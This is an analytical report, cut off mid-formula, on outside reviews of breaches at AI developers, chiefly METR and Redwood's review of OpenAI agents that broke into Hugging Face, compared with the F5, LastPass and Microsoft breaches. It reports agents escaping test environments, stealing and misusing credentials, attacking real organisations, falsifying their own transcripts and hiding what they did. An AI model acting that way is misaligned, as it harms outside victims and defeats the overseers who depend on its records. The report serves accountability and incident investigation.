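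Government bodies may have powers that no hired reviewer has, such as demanding records from several companies at once. Some also hold intelligence about foreign attackers. But their aims differ from the developer's. Police want to identify and prosecute someone, and may ask a victim to keep details quiet. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Government model testers such as AISI understand agents, but may not be trained to investigate break-ins.

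When the suspected intruder is the developer's own agent, one reviewer is rarely enough. A forensic firm can trace the accounts and connections, and an evaluator can work out what the agent was trying to do. They should work from one timeline, so that when the firm finds an unexplained connection in its logs, the evaluator goes back to the transcripts.

Companies that the developer didn't hire may also be able to check its account. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and no reason to protect OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. JFrog, which makes the package-server software, reproduced the weaknesses that OpenAI reported and tested the repairs. A reviewer should ask to speak to such companies directly.

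### Reviewers are targets too

Reviewers collect some of the material that intruders want most, so an intruder who can't breach the developer's systems may try the reviewer's instead. METR, for example, sometimes holds information about models' architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

The March break-in began on a cloud machine belonging to a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data. An app on the machine, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login requirement. The intruder asked an agent on the machine for its access key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the intruder used AI credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses many credits and produces many odd errors. Developers have the same difficulty monitoring research clusters.

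In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data in a database that an outsider could have reached by exploiting a bug. It found no sign that the attackers discovered the bug, and believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It then hired a security lead and expanded its logging.

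Evaluators aren't necessarily less secure than other organisations of their size, and few companies describe their own mistakes so openly. A developer should still decide where the reviewers will keep copies of the evidence and when they will delete them. The copies are usually safest on the developer's own equipment, at its premises, but the developer may then be able to see which files interest the reviewers.

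### Terms to settle beforehand

| Term | What to agree | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether reviewers search for any compromise or explain one known incident | Readers who mistake a narrow answer for a broad one |
| Period | The first and last dates, and who can extend them | An intrusion that started earlier or continued later |
| Data | Raw records or a selection, and the right to test for gaps | Evidence that the developer leaves out, by accident or on purpose |
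| Staff interviews | Who may speak, about what, and whether a manager attends | Silence from staff who fear breaking a rule |
| Running the models | Which versions, with which safeguards off, and how much computing power | Reliance on an agent's own account of its reasons |
| Payment | Who pays, and whether the reviewer can expect more work | Findings softened to keep a client |
| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and whether the report must say so | Hidden removal of embarrassing facts, or publication of dangerous ones |
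| Right to publish | Whether the developer can block or delay the report | A bad result that nobody sees |
| Drafts | Who reads them, and who keeps a record of the changes | Quiet pressure on tone and emphasis |
| Custody of evidence | Where the reviewers store copies, and for how long | Theft from the reviewer |

The right to publish and the right to redact work differently, as two METR reports on Anthropic show. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication and remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But the review was light, and the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from.

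Two weeks later, METR published an assessment based on much deeper access. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

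Giving reviewers more access exposes them to more information that the company wants to keep secret, which can make their report harder for outsiders to check. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers still can't test a conclusion against evidence that is only described.

Secret evidence is a particular problem when experts disagree about its meaning. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity.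 The argument applies fully to a finding about why an agent used a stolen password, but less to a finding that somebody used one on 3 May, because forensic examiners have older and better tested methods.

For a compromise assessment, a reasonable rule would let the developer remove working credentials, unrepaired weaknesses and customers' personal details from the report, but not the fact of an intrusion, its dates, the types of system affected or the gaps in the search. If a weakness is still unrepaired, the parties can agree a date after which the reviewers may publish its details.

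### How METR and Redwood's review measured up

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 29 July it reached an agreement with three reviewers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who was on a contract with METR. They started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days.

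The agreement listed seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was a fair question, even though an answer that blamed the test would be convenient for OpenAI. METR notes that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, and that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat.

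The review's scope excluded several questions that a compromise assessor would have put first. The reviewers were not to judge how far the intruders got, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI investigated and repaired the damage. They were also not to examine whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator rights on the package server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The reviewers did not check independently whether agents had gained those rights earlier. The period covers 18 of the 70 days from 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others on the package server, to 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. It leaves out the first message board,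 the first internet access, and the takeover of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July.

The exclusions mattered even within those dates. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop, but the reviewers had no remit to assess that decision. Almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

The terms on data were better than they first appeared. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI selected the first transcripts, which held only about 30% of the relevant activity. But the reviewers could ask for more, and OpenAI supplied it after they described the gaps in two private reports. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly about how the company had assembled the data.

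METR and Redwood could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking down a model that has broken out of its tests is sensible, but it kept the reviewers from doing an important test of their explanation, which was to rerun the model from chosen points in its transcripts. When Anthropic did this with its own models, the results undermined its first explanation of why they had attacked real companies. Running a supervised copy on an isolated machine might have let the reviewers do the test while keeping the model contained.

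METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. How fast the reviewers could use the credits was just as important. Suppose each of the 1,300 transcripts held a million tokens, which is probably an underestimate. At the initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, a model would need about six and a half hours to read them all 12 times. OpenAI eventually raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to 39 minutes. On a two-day visit, the higher limit could give reviewers time to repeat an analysis that went wrong.

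OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publicly describe the scope and main terms of the review, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others.

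OpenAI read METR's draft and commented on its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, as well as on confidential information. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. That report drew on the reviewers' work, but confirming its claims was outside the review's scope, so readers shouldn't take METR's name in it as an endorsement of the rest.

The reviewers' work therefore can't establish what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of that, and on the company's statement that CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings.

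### The dispute over independence

The day after METR's report came out, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and praised the three researchers. But they objected that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". It would also decide what to do about the findings.

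They also thought the effort far too small for the task. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full-time would need about 32 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. Because the reviewers relied so heavily on AI analysts, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt also wrote that the reviewers' understanding of events changed greatly on the last visit, when they finally had a much fuller set of records.

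METR replies to some of this in the report itself. It thinks bringing in independent researchers early, while a company is still investigating, is very valuable. It describes OpenAI as forthcoming and hopes the exercise will set a precedent. It also admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that the reviewers knew a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

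The admission partly supports the critics, because a reviewer that refuses a fee is still under pressure if its future work depends on access. Gyges (2026) argues more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that personal ties between the organisations would probably disqualify an accountant. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the doubts extend to the whole field.

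Still, the published findings don't seem biased towards OpenAI. The reviewers reported that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts, and they explained at length why their analysis might be wrong. They also pressed OpenAI twice for better data. There is good reason to trust the reviewers on the questions they were allowed to answer.

The critics are right about the limits of the agreement. Even honest reviewers could not report on questions that OpenAI had excluded. Cotra seems to agree with much of this, since Jackson and Ford quote a post in which Cotra argued that outside investigations shouldn't depend on companies volunteering. A developer that wants a more convincing review could let the reviewers set the dates after a first look at the records. It could also publish the terms before the work starts, when nobody knows what the reviewers will find.

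### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it signed the agreement with OpenAI. Companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which AI agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and would investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

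There are plenty of candidates for an independent reviewer. One is METR, whose earlier study of four large developers' most capable internal models documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the models had done, according to The Decoder.

The investigators would first establish what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

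| What METR proposed | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes (for the most thorough investigations) | Out of scope |
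| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI review is best understood as an investigation of this kind. It did not lead to the second stage under the same agreement.

The proposal is about the behaviour of agents, so adopting it in full would not produce a compromise assessment. An investigator could identify the training run in which an agent learned to steal credentials without establishing whether the stolen credentials still worked. But some of the evidence would serve both purposes, because a search of training records for similar behaviour might also reveal earlier, unnoticed break-ins.

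### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has given METR broader terms for reviewing the four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations. The agreement it announced runs for eight weeks at first, both sides can extend it, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms address two weaknesses of the OpenAI review, the fixed dates and the short visits. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the terms worked.

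Anthropic also published the full transcript of its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that run without an agreement.

On 15 October, the company went further and announced standing access for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that the company has given them hardware and workspace.

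A standing team can notice things that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about and see records before anyone deletes them. But it may also grow used to the company's way of thinking. Six people are twice as many as OpenAI hosted in the summer, but they have to understand a whole company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the requirement of financial independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consultancy as another embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so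 it has a commercial interest in public trust in the technology.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so each agreement needs its own terms, and outsiders have to read each one separately.

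### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissals

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four assessors makes it harder for the company to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one group's opinion. But if each has a separate scope, they could miss a compromise in an area that none of them covers.

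Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

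The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, an independent review could suffer. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an assessor may say less to the next one.

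A written agreement can reduce that fear. It should name the subjects staff may discuss, state that they may share confidential information, and promise that nobody will suffer for answering a reviewer's questions in good faith. Reviewers should be able to hold interviews without a manager present. Anthropic's agreement on its four incidents includes permission to share confidential information, which the OpenAI dispute suggests is the most valuable of these terms.

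### Which arrangements allow a search for compromise

| Arrangement | Announced subject | Does it allow a search for compromise? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | No; the extent of the breach was out of scope |
| CrowdStrike at OpenAI | Validation of key findings, and advice on improvements | Possibly; OpenAI's description doesn't settle it |
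| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | The behaviour of Claude in those incidents | Partly; transcripts from other periods could reveal more break-ins by agents |
| METR's standing team at Anthropic | Risk assessment | Partly; a full search would also need the security team's records |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Not as part of the announced work |
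| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | A separate scope for each | Only if one of the scopes includes it |

The term "employee-like access" can mislead, because most employees can't read the company's login records, administrator logs or insider investigations. A risk-assessment team may not be able to either. Someone searching for an outside attacker needs the security team's access and the skill to use it. METR's first published assessment from its deeper access to Anthropic measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which requires very different records.

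Developers could extend the existing arrangements without creating a new institution. An agreement could let embedded evaluators who find signs of unauthorised access call in a forensic firm from a list both sides had approved in advance. The firm would have direct access to the security records and would report to the evaluators as well as to the company's lawyers. The evaluators would also need the right to publish that they had called in the firm, because otherwise the company could receive a report of a breach without anyone outside knowing the report existed.

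## What independent reviews of breached development environments have established

Few AI developers have published a full outside review of a breach, so the best-documented examples come from ordinary software companies. Intruders took source code from LastPass in 2022 and from F5 in 2025. In 2023, intruders used a signing key stolen from Microsoft. Outsiders checked at least part of each company's account of its breach. At LastPass and Microsoft, an important early conclusion proved wrong or unsupported.

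### F5: a clean report on the code that reviewers received

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that manages traffic to websites. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reports that the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder had got into its systems. The intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to a platform where its engineers share knowledge. The intruder took parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about weaknesses that F5 had not yet disclosed, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

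F5 announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. The US Department of Justice had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. In the meantime, the intruder knew about flaws in customers' equipment that the customers had not heard of.

F5 has been much less open about the length of the intrusion. It declined to tell Help Net Security (*F5 data breach*, 2025) how long the attackers had been inside or whether its own staff had spotted them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that F5 representatives had told customers the intrusion had lasted at least 12 months. A letter to F5 from US Senator Cassidy cites a later Bloomberg article that dates the access to 2023. If that is right, the dwell time was about 19 to 31 months.

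CrowdStrike and Mandiant helped F5 investigate the intrusion, while NCC Group and IOActive, two firms that test software for weaknesses, examined the code. According to its letter, NCC Group assessed the security of critical source code "as provided by F5" and reviewed the parts of the build pipeline that F5 had designated as critical. It used 76 consultants for a total of 551 person-days, an average of about seven days each.

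That is a large review by commercial standards, but if a consultant can carefully read 200 lines of code an hour, 551 eight-hour days are only enough for about 880,000 lines. A big product can easily contain more, so someone has to choose what the reviewers read first, and in this case F5 did.

Both firms attested that they had found no critical-severity vulnerabilities in the source code and no evidence of exploited defects in F5's critical software, products or development environment, according to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*. NCC Group added that it had "thus far" found no malicious code, malware or backdoors in the source code it reviewed.

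The attestations do not establish how or when the intruder got in, or what else it read, and they don't cover code that F5 had not handed over. When F5 announced the breach, both firms were still reviewing the remaining code and parts of the build pipeline.

The claim about F5's code became stronger as others repeated it. NCC Group had found nothing suspicious so far in the code it received. F5 told investors that it had no evidence of modification to its software supply chain, and that independent reviews had validated this assessment. Help Net Security then wrote that the two reviewing firms had confirmed that nobody had tampered with the code, although it also mentioned that their work was unfinished.

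A week later, F5's security chief published *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), which admits that "our controls were uneven". It also qualifies one of F5's main assurances by saying that the company knew of no undisclosed critical vulnerabilities, and no reports of attackers exploiting undisclosed ones, "based on our investigation of available logs". F5 doesn't specify how far back those logs went. They would have to go back about two years to cover an intruder who arrived in 2023.

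F5 also replaced the certificates and keys it uses to sign its software, as OpenAI did after the Axios and TanStack attacks. This was sensible whatever the reviewers found, because someone with a stolen signing key could make malicious software appear to come from F5 without altering F5's source code.

NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), an alert from New Zealand's cyber security agency, covers a flaw that F5 had already fixed, believing that attackers could use it only to knock a device offline. In March 2026, new information showed that they could use it to run their own code on the device, and there were reports that some were doing so. The alert doesn't link these attacks to the F5 breach.

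This is consistent with the reviewers' finding about tampering, since an ordinary programming mistake can be as dangerous as a planted one. It is also unclear whether the reviewers examined this component. Still, the case is a reason to read "no critical vulnerabilities" as a description of what people understood in October 2025. A customer who had put off the update because the flaw looked minor would have been exposed.

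### LastPass: contained in August, robbed until October

In August 2022 LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults, detected unusual activity in its development environment. An intruder had used a developer's account to take source code and technical information. ITPro's *LastPass breach* reports the first public account by the chief executive, Karim Toubba, who said the company had seen no evidence of access to customer data or vaults. Tech Newsday's *Attackers steal LastPass Source Code After Compromising Developer Account* (2022) records that LastPass had hired a forensics firm and stated in its advisory that "we have achieved a state of containment".

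LastPass's first investigation, completed with Mandiant's help, found that the intruder had been in the development environment for four days and had not reached customer data or vaults (Anderson, *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer’s Home Computer was Hacked*).

There was good reason to believe LastPass's statement about customer data. The security company Sophos pointed out that LastPass kept its development network separate from its live systems and stored no vaults there, so an intruder in that network had no vaults to steal. That is a better reason for confidence than a search that found nothing. Sophos was more careful about LastPass's statement that the intruder had left no unauthorised changes in the code, because outsiders had only the company's word for it.

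These findings may all be correct for the first intrusion, but LastPass was wrong to conclude that it had contained the breach. According to its later timeline, which the security vendor Uptycs quotes, the first incident ended on 12 August and the same intruder then worked on the company's cloud storage until 26 October. The second intrusion had therefore been under way for 13 days when LastPass announced containment on 25 August.

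The separation between the two environments didn't protect LastPass, because the intruder used information from one to attack the other. The first theft included some of the company's system secrets. LastPass was replacing them, but the intruder used what it had taken "prior to the reset completed by our teams", as SecurityWeek quotes the company.

The stored data was encrypted, so the intruder also needed decryption keys, which only four engineers could access. The intruder broke into one engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media program and installed software that recorded keystrokes. This captured the password to the engineer's corporate vault, which the intruder opened to take the keys. The intruder then copied backups of customers' vaults, in which the passwords were encrypted but the website addresses were not.

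Investigators did not connect the two intrusions at first. Help Net Security's *LastPass breach* quotes the company as saying that the methods and indicators of compromise in the second "were not consistent with those of the first". A sweep for traces of the August intruder would therefore have missed the same intruder in September. According to Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employees Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen*, the company's logs and alerts were on, but the intruder was using a senior engineer's valid credentials, so its activity was hard to distinguish from the engineer's. An automated alert from Amazon, which hosted the storage, eventually exposed the intruder.

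According to Dark Reading, the reported scope of the LastPass breach changed with each disclosure. LastPass disclosed the theft of source code in August, the breach of its cloud storage in November and December, and the attack on the home computer the following February. Customers who had decided in August that they didn't need to act learned at the end of the year that a thief had a copy of their vault.

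An assessor could have avoided the mistake by tracking the stolen information instead of the intruder's habits. LastPass needed a list of every secret the intruder could have read, showing what each one opened, whether staff had replaced it and who had used it since the theft. The list would have included the cloud storage and the few people who could decrypt its contents. LastPass could also reasonably have waited to call the incident "contained" until staff had replaced every secret on the list.

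### Microsoft: a stolen key and an explanation without evidence

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the Microsoft intrusion. On 15 June 2023, its security staff noticed unusual access to the department's email, which Microsoft hosted, and told the company the next day. They had written their own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used detailed records of who had opened which messages. Microsoft charged extra for those records at the time, so a customer on a cheaper plan could not have run the same check.

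The intruders, a group linked to China, used a Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work on company and government mail systems too. The intruders read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

The Cyber Safety Review Board conducted the review. The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and private experts, to study major incidents. Microsoft did not pay the board or choose its questions. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) draws on evidence from 20 organisations and experts.

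By then Microsoft had published its own explanation, in a post of 6 September 2023. It said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the machine's memory, which mistakenly included the key. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, and the intruders had later taken over the account of an engineer with access to that network. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs showing the theft, but called this the most probable route.

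The board found that there was much less evidence for the explanation than readers would have assumed. Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It told the board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

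Better records might have settled the question, but if the theft did happen soon after the crash, even two years of logs would have fallen short, because about 26 months passed before the State Department noticed anything. Microsoft could also have limited the damage without logs. It issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it in March 2021, which would have made it useless to a thief who took it that April. But Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after the manual process caused an outage.

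Microsoft's account described a chain of technical accidents, while the board examined the company's decisions and concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The board supported this by comparing Microsoft with other large cloud providers, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. A forensic firm working for Microsoft would have struggled to get such information from its client's rivals.

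The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and being independent did not help it recover deleted logs. It was also easy to disband. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating separate intrusions into US telephone companies.

### The cases compared

| | F5 (2025) | LastPass (2022) | Microsoft (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the breach | Not disclosed | LastPass found the first intrusion; an Amazon alert exposed the second | The US State Department, a customer |
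| Dwell time | Reportedly at least 12 months, and perhaps since 2023 | Four days, then up to 75 days | At least six weeks in the mailboxes; unknown for the key |
| Reviewer | CrowdStrike and Mandiant for the intrusion; NCC Group and IOActive for the code | Mandiant, hired by LastPass | The Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Evidence available | The logs that survived; source code and pipeline components that F5 selected | Logs in which the intruder looked like an employee | Mail records and interviews, but no logs of the key theft |
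| Conclusion | Source code stolen; no evidence of changes to it | Breach contained, with no access to customer data | Preventable intrusion; cause of the key theft unknown |
| Later correction | One flaw, already fixed, proved more serious than F5 had thought | The same intruder had copied customers' vaults | Microsoft withdrew its claim about the crash dump while the board was finishing its work |

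The Microsoft column gives the board's conclusion, and the correction below it is to the company's earlier account. New information about the flaw led to the correction at F5, and an alert about the second intrusion led to the one at LastPass. Microsoft's correction came after an outsider kept asking about a statement that the company already knew was wrong. None of the three came from a reviewer repeating its own first search, so a developer that closes its investigation when the first report comes out may never find the mistakes in that report.

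The cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often outside reviews are wrong. They are well documented partly because they went badly or involved important customers, and a review that was right the first time attracts less attention.

### What carries over to AI developers

F5's code review is the easiest part for an AI developer to copy, because outside reviewers can read the developer's code and change history and rebuild its ordinary software from source, as they can at any other company. The code that grades models during training deserves particular care, since someone who alters it can influence what every later model learns.

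Reviewers can rarely check a model's weights by repeating the training, so a review like NCC Group's could find no tampering in any of a developer's code and still not establish whether somebody had altered the model itself. If a developer announces that reviewers found no tampering in its "pipeline", that may not cover the training data or the weights.

F5 also benefited from its customers having copies of its software. Help Net Security reported a count of around 680,000 BIG-IP systems visible on the public internet in October 2025, and an intruder inside F5 could not quietly change the copies on all of them. Reviewers can compare F5's archive with customers' copies of releases that predate the intrusion. Nobody outside an AI developer has a copy of an unreleased model. The developer could partly compensate by giving an outside party the cryptographic hash of each checkpoint as training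 proceeds, so that an intruder who later changed a checkpoint could not also change the hash held outside.

The theft of model weights is also harder to remedy than the theft of information about software flaws. F5 could make the stolen information less valuable by fixing the flaws, and it counted 24,000 downloads of the new versions within about a week. An AI developer could respond similarly if somebody stole its notes on how to get round a model's safeguards. But it can't recall stolen weights, and updating its own copy doesn't change the thief's. A review that arrives 67 days later can therefore explain the loss of weights but will rarely limit it.

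The LastPass case applies to AI developers with little change, because research environments contain many credentials for other systems. OpenAI's agents exploited leftover key material in much the same way on 19 July 2026. A developer also can't replace what a model learned during an intrusion the way it would replace a password, so its list of things to replace should include any models that were training at the time.

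AI developers can't rely on customers to notice stolen weights the way the State Department noticed the Microsoft breach. The intruders at Microsoft had to use the stolen key on other people's mailboxes, which left traces there. Hugging Face also had its own evidence of what OpenAI's agents had done. But someone who steals weights can run them on private machines without touching anyone else's systems, so there may be no other victim to raise the alarm. This makes the developer's own records of who read the weights and what left its network more important.

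Microsoft's crash dump explanation also closely resembles Anthropic's first explanation of why its models had attacked real organisations, which Anthropic later conceded was too confident. Both companies published a plausible cause early, under pressure to explain themselves. Anthropic corrected its account within about two months, while Microsoft took more than six. A developer can protect itself by stating which parts of its account are hypotheses and what evidence would confirm them. This also gives outside reviewers specific points to ask about later.

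The board's independent scope may be the hardest part of its review to reproduce. The board could examine Microsoft's decisions because Microsoft did not write its terms. By contrast, F5 selected the code that its reviewers read, and OpenAI set the dates for METR and Redwood. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will be closer to the position of F5's reviewers than to the board's, unless their contracts let them decide what to examine.

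## What a finding of no evidence is worth

When assessors find no intruder, either nobody got in or the records could not have shown an intrusion, and it can be hard to tell which. CISA and the US Coast Guard searched the network of a critical infrastructure organisation at its invitation and found no evidence of an intruder (CISA, 2025). But they could not look for every method of attack in their plan, partly because the logs were too poor. Workstations weren't sending their logs to the central store, nobody was recording commands in full, and the logs didn't go back far enough for a thorough search.

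The searchers also found scripts containing administrator passwords that worked on many workstations. With the organisation's permission, they used one to log in to a workstation and then moved from it to another. Without workstation logs in the central store, they could not check whether an intruder had done the same. A reader who saw only the words "did not identify evidence of malicious cyber activity" would not know about the passwords or the gap in the logs.

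### Four findings

Assessors can avoid this problem by giving each part of the environment one of four findings. The details in the sample wording below are invented.

| Finding | When to use it | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise confirmed | The evidence has no reasonable innocent explanation | "An unauthorised person used two administrator accounts on the package server from 3 to 19 May. We do not know how this person obtained them." |
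| Compromise suspected | Traces suggest an intrusion, and the assessors could neither confirm it nor explain them | "On 7 May an account read 40 secrets for the first time. Its owner has left, and no record explains the activity. The cloud provider's network logs might settle the question." |
| No evidence, with good coverage | The assessors searched records that would probably have shown an intrusion | "We found no evidence of compromise on the machines that store weights between 1 January and 30 June. We had login, network and storage records for 58 of the 60 machines, and we found 31 of the 40 traces that a test team had planted." |
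| Not determinable | Records are missing, or an intruder could have altered them | "We cannot say whether anybody copied weights in March, because the developer had deleted that month's storage logs before we arrived." |

A suspicion can stay unresolved for ordinary reasons. In a review of its 2025 compromise assessments, the security vendor Kaspersky found that poor communication within the client organization hampered the response in 32% of projects (*Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps*). For example, administrators could not quickly confirm whether a file was legitimate, or the people who knew how a system used to look had left.

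"Not determinable" is often the only accurate answer, though companies may resist it because it sounds like a failure by the assessors. *Summary of incident investigation and compromise assessment projects, 2024–2025*, published by the Russian security vendor Positive Technologies, acknowledges that the company's investigators can't always work out how many systems or accounts an intruder reached, because too many traces are gone.

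"Good coverage" should be defined as a percentage, which can be calculated correctly only from a complete inventory. Kaspersky found gaps in the inventory in 25% of its projects. Suppose assessors search 950 of the 1,000 machines on a developer's list and report 95% coverage. If the developer has another 200 machines not on the list, the true figure is 79%. The developer and the assessors should agree on what counts as good coverage before the search, because afterwards both will be tempted to accept whatever they achieved.

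### What a clean result does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a compromise after a clean result. It needs three inputs: the chance of a compromise before the search (the prior), the share of intrusions the search finds, and how often it raises a false alarm. The inputs here are illustrative, not measured.

If 100 of 1,000 similar developers have an intruder, the prior is 10%. A search that finds 70% of intrusions catches 70 and misses 30. If the false alarm rate is 5%, 45 of the 900 developers without an intruder get a false alarm and 855 get a clean result. There are 885 clean results in all, and 30 of them, or 3.4%, are wrong.

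With p for the prior, d for the share of intrusions found and f for the false alarm rate, the chance of a compromise after a clean result is:

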